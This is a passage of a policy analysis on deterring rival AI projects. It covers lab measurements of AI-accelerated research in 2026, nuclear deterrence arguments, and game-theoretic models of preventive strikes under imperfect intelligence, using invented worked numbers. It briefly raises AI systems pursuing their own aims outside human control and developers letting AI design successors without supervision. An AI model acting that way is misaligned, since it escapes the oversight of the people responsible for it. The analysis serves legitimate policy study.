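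Lambert (2026) takes a position between these views in *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is already transforming research jobs and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

This argument was almost entirely theoretical until the autumn of 2026, when several developers published figures on the share of their own research that AI was doing.

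According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference (running a finished model). Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

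Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and tasks of a few hours are short compared with a research project. The company's staff have very capable assistants, which is still some way from automated AI research.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview at the end of November, without giving figures, that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

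The phrase can mean very different things. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing that work without the scientists. A foreign analyst who took the phrase literally might conclude that Google had begun the process that MAIM is supposed to deter.

The evidence for rapid acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic, which gave the evaluation group METR unusual access. METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

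Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

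A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger speed-up in the work of individual researchers. A model's capability depends on both software and hardware:

effective computing power = software efficiency × training hardware

If hardware and software used to contribute equally to growth, and hardware keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten.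 Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly concludes that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away.

The steps are reasonable, but squaring a number magnifies any error in it. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. On the same assumption of equal contributions, and with AI given all the credit, 1.3 implies a labour speed-up of about 2.6 and 3 implies one of 25, before allowing for harder ideas. A labour speed-up of 25 would suggest that Anthropic is much closer to automated AI research than one of 2.6 would.

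*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. The lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 times those OpenAI had observed in its own work, and 41 times those Google had observed in its own. The gap had also been growing. A state watching a rival can often run the tests but cannot see the work, so the gap is a likely source of false alarms.

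These findings are somewhat less contradictory than they look, because AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. They show that AI is speeding up at least one leading developer, but not when the last human researcher will become unnecessary or what will happen to the pace of progress after that.

### The developers do not know either

Anthropic has a written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and read only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

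METR's staff had a related disagreement with Anthropic about whether its earlier models had crossed an early warning threshold that the company itself had set. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agree that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

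More data would not necessarily settle the matter. Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. But METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about how to combine it. The measurements may also get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter most for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

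Even perfect spying may not reveal how much time is left before a rival gains a decisive capability, because the rival may not know either. An intelligence service with eleven weeks inside the rival's laboratory, including interviews and internal data, might learn only that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. If the remaining work would have taken three years at the old pace, it would now take between one year and about two years and four months. That estimate assumes that the amount of work left is known and the speed stays constant, and neither is likely.

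A spy could still find out what the developers intend, such as whether they have decided to let AI systems design the next model without supervision. Such a decision is easier to discover than how far the developers have left to go, but a state that learned of it would not know how quickly the work would succeed.

### Could any AI disarm a nuclear power?

Countries could tolerate some uncertainty about timing if being late were not fatal. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it would not be fatal for a nuclear power. He says nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it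 quite safe from invasion. AI that made a country vastly richer or gave it better drones would not change this. To escape nuclear deterrence, that country would need either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The defender can also add decoys or move its weapons at random, so that an attacker could not predict their movements by reasoning alone. A cyberattack on the command system might disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

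Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. Hendrycks raised the fear that AI might make submarines easy to find at sea. Fearon answers that an American, Russian or Chinese missile submarine could move to a large lake in its own country, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces.

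Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a superintelligent state might field new weapons fast enough to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's countermeasures take time to build. A country that learns its submarines can be detected cannot hide a new arsenal within a month. His case is therefore strong if AI advances over many years and weaker in a fast takeoff, so how decisive the last step would be depends partly on how sudden it is.

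Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He regards this as fanciful, and objects to debates in which one side can invent any power it likes for a future AI. The objection is fair, although some uncertainty about what superintelligence could do is unavoidable. He takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own aims. This leaves out one of the main reasons for MAIM, since an AI outside human control might not be deterred by the threat of nuclear retaliation.

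A nuclear arsenal also protects a government from conquest better than from decline. Delaney writes that China might fear near-total disempowerment, which for him includes losing its position as a great power even if the Communist Party stays in charge. Fearon's argument gives China little reason to feel safe from that loss. But Delaney agrees with Fearon that disarming a nuclear state would be very hard, possibly even for an early superintelligence. A failed attempt could leave that state with dozens of warheads to launch in reply.

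Given Fearon's argument, a rival probably could not safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power soon after reaching superintelligence. The argument does not rule this out over a longer period, and it gives no reassurance to states without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a great power has time to wait for better evidence before it attacks an AI project, and the most urgent reason for MAIM becomes much weaker.

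### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, writes that the speed of progress and the real consequences of reaching AGI matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect them to be. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to become capable of a disarming strike has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

This makes Fearon's argument less useful in practice but does not refute it. Fearon expects leaders to avoid a disarming strike partly because they could never test one and so could not estimate its chance of success. But the watching state also cannot test whether its own weapons would survive such a strike. Its leaders may not want to stake the country on their survival, even if its generals may think it probable.

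Mistaken beliefs can also prevent an attack. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might not want to attack an American project if they thought China could copy the technology and put it to better use, or if they doubted that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but thinks that both countries currently see the race much as he does. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, and most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI well matters as much as inventing it. He expects leaders on both sides to see that progress is slow and uneven, and to be calmed by it. The Anthropic study makes this less certain, because people who had examined the same company closely still disagreed about how fast it was progressing.

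### Is a long race or a fast one more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. When states cannot tell what a rival has or intends, they assume the worst and may decide to strike before they fall further behind. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this argument, a faster transition to AGI would shorten that period. Once it arrives, AGI might even help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or a threat.

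Miles Brundage, who expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, thinks speed itself is the danger. Developers in a race have less time to make their systems safe. He observes that outside testers used to have months with some new models and now often have days or weeks. Governments would have even less time to adapt. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. If leaders thought a rival was about to neutralize their nuclear weapons, Brundage writes, the perceived need to strike first "could become overwhelming", even with incomplete information.

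If there is a 1% chance each month that a misjudgement leads to an attack, the risk is about 21% over a two-year race and about 6% over a six-month one. This is why Kreps prefers speed. But a faster race might also raise the monthly risk. If it rose to 5%, the risk over six months would be about 26%, slightly more than over two years at the slower pace. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a shorter race is safer only if it does not make each month much more dangerous.

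Kreps also assumes that governments can follow a rival's progress moderately well, through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. Her argument concerns a fast race that both sides can see. She accepts that states may have reasons to hide their work, and that a state that discloses its work while its rival does not could end up at a disadvantage. If progress is fast and hidden, rivals get neither the reassurance she hopes for nor the time that Brundage thinks they need.

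## Does the threat still deter if forbidden work can be hidden?

A threat to attack forbidden AI work can deter a rival from doing it, even if the watching state sees only part of the work. Deterrence depends on the detection probability, the chance that the watching state finds out in time that forbidden work is under way. If it is high enough, the developing state does not try, and no attack takes place. If it is too low, some states do the work in secret, and the watching state also attacks some that are doing nothing forbidden. Political scientists and economists worked this out for secret nuclear weapons programmes, which only partly resemble AI projects.

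### Debs and Monteiro's model

The usual explanation of preventive war is that one state's economy grows quickly and another state attacks before the balance of power tips. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts of power come instead from military investments. This helps deterrence, because a threat might persuade a government not to build a weapon but could hardly persuade it to stop its economy from growing.

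The model has two states and two periods. In the first period, the developing state secretly decides whether to invest in new military power. If it invests, it pays immediately but becomes stronger only in the second period, which gives the watching state time to attack.

Before it decides, the watching state receives imperfect intelligence about whether the rival has invested. This intelligence detects investment with a fixed probability and never gives a false alarm. If it detects nothing, the watching state still can't be sure that the rival has not invested.

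The watching state then either attacks or offers the rival a share of whatever they are disputing, such as territory. The rival can accept the offer or fight. An attack in the first period cancels the investment. Otherwise, the two states bargain again in the second period, and a state that has armed gets a better deal because it would now do better in a war.

What happens depends on the costs:

- If arming costs more than it would gain, the developing state does not arm.
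- If a preventive war would cost the watching state more than the rival's new strength would, it lets the rival arm, and peace holds.
- If arming is worthwhile for one side and attacking is worthwhile for the other, the outcome depends on intelligence.

In the last of these cases, Debs and Monteiro prove that the threat deters if

(1 − detection probability) × gain from arming ≤ cost of arming

The left side is what the developing state can expect to gain if the watching state attacks only when it has proof. With perfect transparency this gain is zero, so the developing state never arms and the watching state never has to attack.

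If the detection probability is too low, neither state can settle on a single course. When the watching state attacks only on proof, the developing state will arm and hope to escape notice. Expecting this, the watching state will attack even without proof. But if the developing state is certain of an attack, it will not waste money on arming. The watching state then has no reason to attack, which gives the developing state a reason to arm again.

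In the only equilibrium, the developing state arms with some probability, and the watching state sometimes attacks without having seen any sign of arming. This is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that each side randomises and neither could do better by changing its own odds. Governments do not decide on war at random, so the probabilities are better read as what each side can expect the other to do when it cannot observe the other's deliberations.

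### An example with numbers

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. It leaves out the bargaining. "Racing" means doing the forbidden work, and an innocent state is one that is not racing.

- Racing costs the developing state 1 and gains it 20 if no strike stops it.
- A strike costs the developing state 10, whether or not it was racing.
- A strike costs the watching state 10 and always stops a race.
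- A race that nobody stops costs the watching state 100.

The watching state detects racing with probability *q*. It never has a false alarm, and it always strikes when it detects racing.

Suppose first that it strikes only then. The developing state's expected payoff from racing is

20(1 − *q*) − 10*q* − 1 = 19 − 30*q*

Staying out of the race pays 0, so the threat deters if *q* is at least 19/30, or about 63%. More generally,

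detection probability needed = (gain − cost of racing) / (gain + damage from a strike)

Above that level, nobody races or strikes. The watching state can therefore deter all races even if it would fail to detect more than a third of them.

Suppose that *q* is 50%. If the watching state struck only on proof, racing would be worth 4 to the developing state, so it would race. Let *p* be the probability that the developing state races, and *s* the probability that the watching state strikes when it sees nothing. A state will randomise only if its two options are equally good, which gives one equation for each state.

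For the developing state,

payoff from racing = 20 × 0.5(1 − *s*) − 10 × (0.5 + 0.5*s*) − 1 = 4 − 15*s*

payoff from not racing = −10*s*

These are equal when *s* is 0.8, so the watching state strikes 80% of the time when it sees nothing.

The watching state has to work out how likely it is that a quiet rival is racing. By Bayes' rule,

chance of racing, given silence = 0.5*p* / (1 − 0.5*p*)

It loses 10 if it strikes and, on average, 100 times this chance if it holds back. The two losses are equal when the chance is 10%, which happens when *p* is 2/11, or about 18%.

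In 1,100 such situations, the developing state would race 200 times. The watching state would detect and strike 100 of these races, strike another 80 on suspicion, and miss 20. It would also strike in 720 of the 900 cases in which the developing state was not racing. In all, 720 of its 900 strikes, or 80%, would hit an innocent state.

The developing state loses 8 on average and the watching state loses 10, but neither would lose anything if *q* were above 63%. Even a state that would like to race is better off if its rival can see well enough to deter it.

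The outcome changes with the detection probability as follows:

| Detection probability | Developing state races | Watching state strikes when it sees nothing | Chance of any strike | Share of strikes that hit an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 25% | 13% | 92% | 92% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| 60% | 22% | 50% | 57% | 69% |
| 64% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

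Better detection reduces both the number of strikes and the share that are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro prove this for their own model. But as detection improves, racing becomes more common until detection reaches the threshold, at which point racing stops. Racing increases at first because finding no evidence of it is more reassuring when intelligence is good, so the developing state can race more often before the lack of evidence becomes suspicious. A government that improved its spying from poor to mediocre might find more cheating and conclude that the money was wasted, even though the risk of war had fallen.

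### How much a strike has to hurt

The 63% threshold depends heavily on the damage a strike does beyond stopping the race. In Debs and Monteiro's model there is no such damage. A preventive war leaves the target with what it would have got from the bargain, so a state that arms and is attacked loses only its investment. If a strike in the example does the developing state no extra damage, the required detection probability rises to 95%. At 50% detection, the watching state would strike 90% of the time when it detected no forbidden work.

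Deterrence purely by denial can work in theory, but the watching state has to detect nearly every attempt at forbidden work. If a strike inflicted a loss of 100 on the developing state, a detection probability of 16% would be enough. These results quantify the objection from Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state facing only sabotage has little reason not to attempt the work.

This creates a dilemma for MAIM. Remote data centres and mild sabotage, which Hendrycks favours, would save lives, but a state caught doing forbidden work would lose less, so the watching state would need better intelligence to deter the same project. Harsher threats would deter with less intelligence, but a nuclear-armed victim would be more likely to retaliate.

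The threshold also rises with the size of the prize, to about 99% if racing gained the developing state 1,000 instead of 20. If the watching state also lost 1,000 from an unstopped race, and detection were 50%, it would strike a quiet rival more than 99% of the time, and about 98% of its strikes would hit innocent states. No real government behaves like this towards a nuclear power, partly because it would lose far more than 10 by striking. But the calculation shows that higher stakes do not make deterrence easier when neither side can see well, because they make cheating more tempting and weak suspicions more alarming.

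### Why cheaper and more effective strikes hit more innocent states

Suppose the original numbers hold, including 50% detection, except that the watching state loses 5 instead of 10 when it strikes. It will now strike if it thinks there is a 5% chance that a quiet rival is racing. The developing state then races 2/21 of the time, or about 10%, instead of 18%.

The watching state's chance of striking a quiet rival stays at 80%, because it depends on what the developing state stands to gain or lose, which has not changed. Fewer states race, so more of the quiet ones are innocent. The chance that the watching state strikes an innocent state therefore rises from 65% to 72%, and the share of strikes that hit innocent states rises from 80% to 89%.

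Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion about strikes that are more effective. In a longer version of their model, a preventive war stops the target from arming for a set number of periods, after which it can try again. A war that prevents arming for ten years is more attractive than one that prevents it for two, if the attacker's losses are the same. Making strikes more effective therefore has the same unwelcome result as reducing the attacker's losses. Fewer states arm, and the attacker is more likely to hit one that is not arming.

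Strikes can be too weak to deter. If a war would delay the rival too little to be worth fighting, the watching state will not fight, and the rival will arm without being attacked. More effective strikes make the threat worth carrying out, which helps when intelligence is good. When intelligence is poor, they reduce cheating but also lead to more mistaken attacks.

The longer model also lets the watching state offer a better deal in every period in exchange for restraint. Debs and Monteiro find that this sometimes keeps the peace, but the concessions also give the watching state a reason for war, because a successful attack would end the need to make them. A deal is possible only if the watching state would lose less from the necessary concessions than from a war, with the war's losses spread over the time it gains. A deal is possible in fewer cases when strikes are highly effective, and it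 is not guaranteed even when both sides are patient.

Later work by Bas and Coe suggests that the timing of an offer also matters. In their account, states are most likely to agree to stop a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep working. If the same is true of AI, a watching state known to offer good terms at the last moment would encourage its rivals to keep working until they are close to success.

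### Does better intelligence make an attack less likely?

Debs and Monteiro assume that a warning is always correct. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, drop this assumption. In their model, the attacker receives an intelligence signal of either "bomb" or "no bomb", which is equally likely to be right in both cases. A state without a bomb can prove that it has none by opening its facilities, but some governments would rather be attacked than lose face this way.

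If the builder wants the bomb badly enough, the attacker's behaviour changes when the accuracy of the reports it receives passes a critical level. Below that level, the attacker always strikes after a report of a bomb and sometimes strikes after a report of no bomb. Above it, the attacker sometimes holds back after a report of a bomb and never strikes after a report of no bomb.

A government trusts a warning less when its intelligence is better, because good intelligence deters most rivals from building a bomb. A warning then comes as a surprise, and the government has to consider that it may be one of the rare mistakes. When its intelligence is poor, the government expects the rival to be building a bomb with or without a warning.

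Jelnov and colleagues give an example in which the attacker's intelligence is right 80% of the time and the attacker strikes in 73% of cases. When the rival has not built a bomb but refuses inspection, the attacker still strikes 37.5% of the time after a correct report that there is no bomb, because it knows that such reports are often wrong.

But only about 11% of the strikes in that example hit innocent targets, compared with 80% in the detection example above, mainly because the attacker needs to be surer before it strikes. With Jelnov and colleagues' numbers, it strikes when the chance of a bomb is above about 53%. In the detection example, a 10% chance is enough, because the attacker loses ten times as much from an unstopped race as from a strike. If governments see a rival's decisive AI capability as a catastrophe and expect to lose fairly little from sabotage, they will act on weak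 suspicions, and most of their targets will be innocent.

Both sides gain from more accurate intelligence in this model. The builder gains because the attacker strikes less often, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the builder might even want to leak information about itself. As in the detection example, more accurate intelligence increases bomb-building up to the critical level of accuracy and reduces it only above that level.

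A builder may also be able to corrupt the attacker's information. *Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024) models a case where some builders can turn the attacker's signal into random noise, and the attacker does not know which ones. The more strongly the attacker suspects interference, the more readily it strikes. This deters some builders from forbidden work, but the attacker also strikes more builders who have done none. Greater suspicion never benefits either side and often harms both.

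Ma and colleagues explain that a builder's promise to give up the means of deception is not credible, because the builder would gain by breaking it if the attacker believed it. AI developers also have ways to deceive, such as planting messages for eavesdroppers. Even if a developer never uses them, a rival has a reason to doubt that silence means no forbidden work is under way.

These results assume that both sides know how good the intelligence is, which spy agencies work hard to prevent. Ma and Biran (2023) find in *Attacking a nuclear facility* that if only the attacker knows how accurate its intelligence is, better accuracy may not help the builder at all. The builder's estimate of the accuracy is what restrains both sides, because a builder that expects to be found out builds less, which gives the attacker less reason to strike. An earlier working paper, *Attacking a Nuclear Facility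 with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019), finds that a builder can even benefit from overestimating a weak intelligence service, because the resulting caution may save it from an attack.

Secret knowledge of a rival's laboratory can help a state choose targets, but it does little to deter unless the rival is convinced that the state can see the research. Showing the rival evidence may reveal how the state obtained it, and the rival can then dismiss the spy or fix the security flaw. Satellite photographs are easier to show, but they would not convince the rival that the state can see the research.

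Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, are less optimistic about intelligence gathering. They model a nuclear programme that advances by chance while a rival state watches imperfectly and waits to attack until success seems imminent. Luck in both the research and the spying leads to surprise breakthroughs, crises over suspected progress and mistaken wars. They also find that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, can encourage a state to start one. A plausible reason is that a state has less fear of attack in the early stages if it expects its rival to watch and wait. Sabotage meant to slow AI projects might likewise encourage states to start them, although Bas and Coe studied only nuclear programmes.

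### Lake's objections

Debs and Monteiro used the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory. David Lake, whose account of the war they had challenged, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He called the model an important addition to the theory of war and said he agreed with far more of it than he disputed, but he thought it left out much of what had gone wrong.

Lake first objects that an innocent state may not want to look innocent. Saddam Hussein had no active programme, but he left others in doubt because he also wanted to deter Iran and a possible revolt at home. Debs and Monteiro had answered that it is hard to prove a negative, and that their model does not depend on the target bluffing. Lake accepts this logic but thinks it does not explain why the bargaining failed in practice.

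AI companies have other audiences too, such as investors, customers and recruits. A chief executive who talks about recursive self-improvement may be trying to impress them and, unlike Saddam, may not realize that a rival government is treating the words as evidence that it should attack.

Lake also questions whether there was much uncertainty. Nearly everyone in Washington, and everyone in the Bush administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. When a government is that convinced, its spies' failure to find anything does not make it less likely to attack.

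Good detection prevents a strike only if the watching state also believes that its threat has worked. In the detection example, if *q* is 70%, the threat should deter completely, and finding nothing should reassure the watching state. But suppose its leaders are convinced, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, that there is at least a 27% chance that the rival is racing. After finding nothing, they would still put the chance at 10% or more, which is enough for a strike.

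Finally, Lake argues that the administration badly underestimated the cost of the war because it defined success as removing Saddam and ignored what governing Iraq would involve. A rational model can include the cost of war but cannot explain why a government gets it so wrong. In the example, leaders who think a strike costs 5 when it costs 10 will strike on half the evidence they should require.

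Lake concludes that a rational model can predict a war without being the right explanation of it. That is fair, but his objections do not make the threat look safer. Prejudice, bluffing and wishful thinking about the costs would add mistaken attacks to those that Debs and Monteiro expect from governments that reason perfectly.

### One rival with one secret project

The models have one state that might build something dangerous and another that watches. The United States and China are both trying to advance, so each can try to go faster instead of striking or accepting defeat. The models leave out this option, which makes striking less necessary if the race is close. But because both states are trying to advance, neither is innocent in quite the way the models require.

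The attacker in the nuclear models is also the stronger state, which wants to keep its advantage over a weaker one. Under MAIM, the state that has fallen behind attacks the leader. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

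A country may also have several projects, and whether this helps it hide depends on what the watching state does when it finds one. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 63% chance of being detected. If the watching state strikes only the projects it finds, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will survive. But if it treats a single discovery as proof that the whole country is racing, and can strike all five, extra projects make the country easier to catch. Even a 20% chance of detecting each project would give a 67% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to deter in the example.

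Striking every project because of one discovery is hard to justify if the projects belong to competing companies. The government might not know what a company is doing, and then a threat against the government deters the company only if officials can find out and stop it. In the models, the state that makes the decision also suffers the attack.

### A yes-or-no decision

In these models, a state either arms or does not. But AI companies are automating their research gradually, so a law-abiding developer would never have had to choose between automating none of it and all of it.

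The assumption that there are no false alarms is therefore unrealistic, because a watching state will sometimes mistake legitimate work for forbidden work.

In the example, any chance of a false alarm makes complete deterrence impossible. If the threat worked perfectly and nobody raced, every alarm would be false, and the watching state would have no reason to act on one. But if it ignored alarms, its rival could race safely. Responding to alarms is worthwhile only if the rival occasionally does race.

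If false alarms are rare, the result is still much better than with poor detection. Suppose the watching state detects 80% of races and wrongly flags 5% of innocent states. In equilibrium, the developing state races only about 0.7% of the time, and the watching state strikes after about 81% of alarms. The chance of any strike is about 4.5%. Because races are rare, nine out of ten strikes hit innocent states.

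A 4.5% risk of a strike might look acceptable if a government faced it only once. If it faced the same risk every year for ten years, and each year were independent, the chance of at least one strike would be about 37%. This is a good reason to keep MAIM temporary, as its supporters intend.

### A strike that works

In the example, a strike always stops the race. Sabotage of an AI project might miss the important site, or the developers might have a copy of the model elsewhere. If a strike works with probability *e*, and a race that survives still gains the developing state 20, the detection probability needed becomes

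19 / (20*e* + 10)

If a strike works half the time, the chance of detection needed to deter racing rises from 63% to 95%. If it works less than 45% of the time, racing is worthwhile even when detection is certain. Defenders of MAIM therefore have to show that rivals can reliably stop an AI project as well as detect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue reasonably that large data centres are vulnerable. But destroying a building does not destroy what researchers have learned, and a state that still has its model weights could resume work on other hardware. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the strike might delay the state by only a few months. Delaney's benchmark for an effective attack was a delay of six months, which is short compared with the years a government would hope to gain from a preventive war.

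A brief delay could still be valuable if the watching state used it to catch up or negotiate. If it could do neither, it would have to strike repeatedly, risking retaliation each time. At some point, letting the rival continue would be better for it than attacking again. The models predict peace in that case, even though the threat has failed to deter the rival.

### A known threshold

In Debs and Monteiro's model, both states know that the investment will increase the investing state's power in the next period, and by how much. This assumption is roughly reasonable for a bomb, since physicists know how much enriched uranium one needs. Nobody has a corresponding figure for AI or knows how long the forbidden work would take.

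A faster project gives spies less time to discover it, so they are less likely to succeed. Suppose they have an 80% chance of discovering a secret project that takes a year, and that the risk of discovery is constant throughout. Their chance falls to 55% if the project takes six months and to 33% if it takes three. With the numbers in the example, the threat deters only if the project takes at least seven and a half months.

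If the developing state believes its project will take three months and the watching state believes it will take a year, both may act sensibly on their own estimates, and their choices may still lead to an attack. The developing state starts work because it expects to finish before anyone notices. The watching state relies on its threat and is shocked when it finds the project well advanced.

A company might also cross an unknown threshold through a series of ordinary improvements. A higher chance of detection would not deter that company, because nobody there has decided to race.

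## When would an unsure state strike, and when would it wait?

In the detection example, each state adjusted its behaviour to what the other was likely to do. A government in a crisis has a narrower problem, because its rival is either racing or not and it has to act on the evidence it has. The numbers are again invented. As before, the watching state loses 10 if it strikes and 100 if nobody stops a race.

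### Why high stakes lower the standard of proof

As in the detection example, a 10% chance that the rival is racing is enough to justify a strike. More generally, if the government has to choose once and for all between striking and doing nothing,

standard of proof = cost of a strike / cost of an unstopped race

An unsure state would strike on weak evidence, because failing to stop a race is much worse than striking needlessly. If an unstopped race did 1,000 units of harm, a 1% chance that the rival was racing would justify a strike. A criminal court, by contrast, would acquit a defendant who was 10% likely to be guilty, because it considers convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one.

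A government needs to be more certain before it launches a more dangerous strike. Suppose that attacking a nuclear power carries a 5% chance of a war that causes a loss of 1,000. The average loss from a strike rises from 10 to 60, and the government now has to be 60% sure before attacking. Whether weak evidence justifies an attack therefore depends heavily on how leaders expect the victim to respond.

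The watching state can also reduce what it would lose from a missed takeoff. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. If such measures cut the loss from 100 to 30, the state would need to be 33% sure of a takeoff before striking, up from 10%.

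Some of the danger may remain even after a successful strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states deciding when to deploy an AGI that might ruin them both. Each would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so its size cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting, and a bigger catastrophe does not slow the race. A similar subtraction applies to strikes, which the paper does not consider. Suppose 40 of the 100 comes from the risk that the rival loses control of its AI. If the watching state would run the same risk itself a year later, a strike saves it only 60, and the standard rises to about 17%.

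### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 5% of rivals are racing, and the warning system flags 80% of them but also 10% of the others. Among 1,000 rivals, it would flag 40 of the 50 that are racing and 95 of the 950 that are not. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, would be correct.

A 30% chance that the rival is racing is three times the standard of proof, so the government strikes, although seven in ten such strikes would hit a state that was not racing. By its own estimates, striking is still the better policy, because ignoring an alarm would lead to an average loss of 30. But its leaders might not realise how often they would be wrong. An official who hears that the system catches 80% of racers could easily take an alarm to mean an 80% chance that the rival is racing.

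A second, independent alarm would raise the chance to 77%. But both alarms might come from the same informant or the same satellite photographs, in which case the second would add little.

The answer also depends on the assumption that 5% of rivals are racing. If only 1% were, an alarm would mean a 7% chance that the rival was racing, and the government should ignore it. If 20% were, the chance would be 67%. Nobody can look this figure up, because there are no past bids for superintelligence to count. It would have to come from officials' general opinion of the rival, so two governments with identical evidence could reasonably disagree about whether to attack.

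### What waiting is worth

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold writes that a government that suspects a breakthrough can either attack or wait for information that might clarify the situation. Tan explains that in the standard theory of investment, waiting is more valuable when an irreversible mistake would do more damage, but less valuable when there is a danger of coming second.

Suppose that, after an alarm, one more period will reveal for certain whether the rival is racing. If it is, it crosses the threshold during that period with probability *x*, and the government loses 100. If it is racing but has not yet crossed, the government strikes at a cost of 10. If it is innocent, the government leaves it alone. With a 30% chance of racing,

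cost of waiting = 0.3 × [100*x* + 10(1 − *x*)] = 3 + 27*x*

Striking at once means a loss of 10, so waiting is better if *x*, the chance of being too late to stop a racing rival, is below 7/27, or about 26%. The government should accept a risk of almost that size because it will probably find that it has no need to strike.

The more strongly it suspects the rival, the less risk it should take:

| Chance that the rival is racing | Waiting is better if *x* is below |
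|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 1% |

Higher stakes also make waiting harder to justify. If the loss from an unstopped race were 1,000, a government that put the chance of racing at 30% should wait only if *x* were below about 2%.

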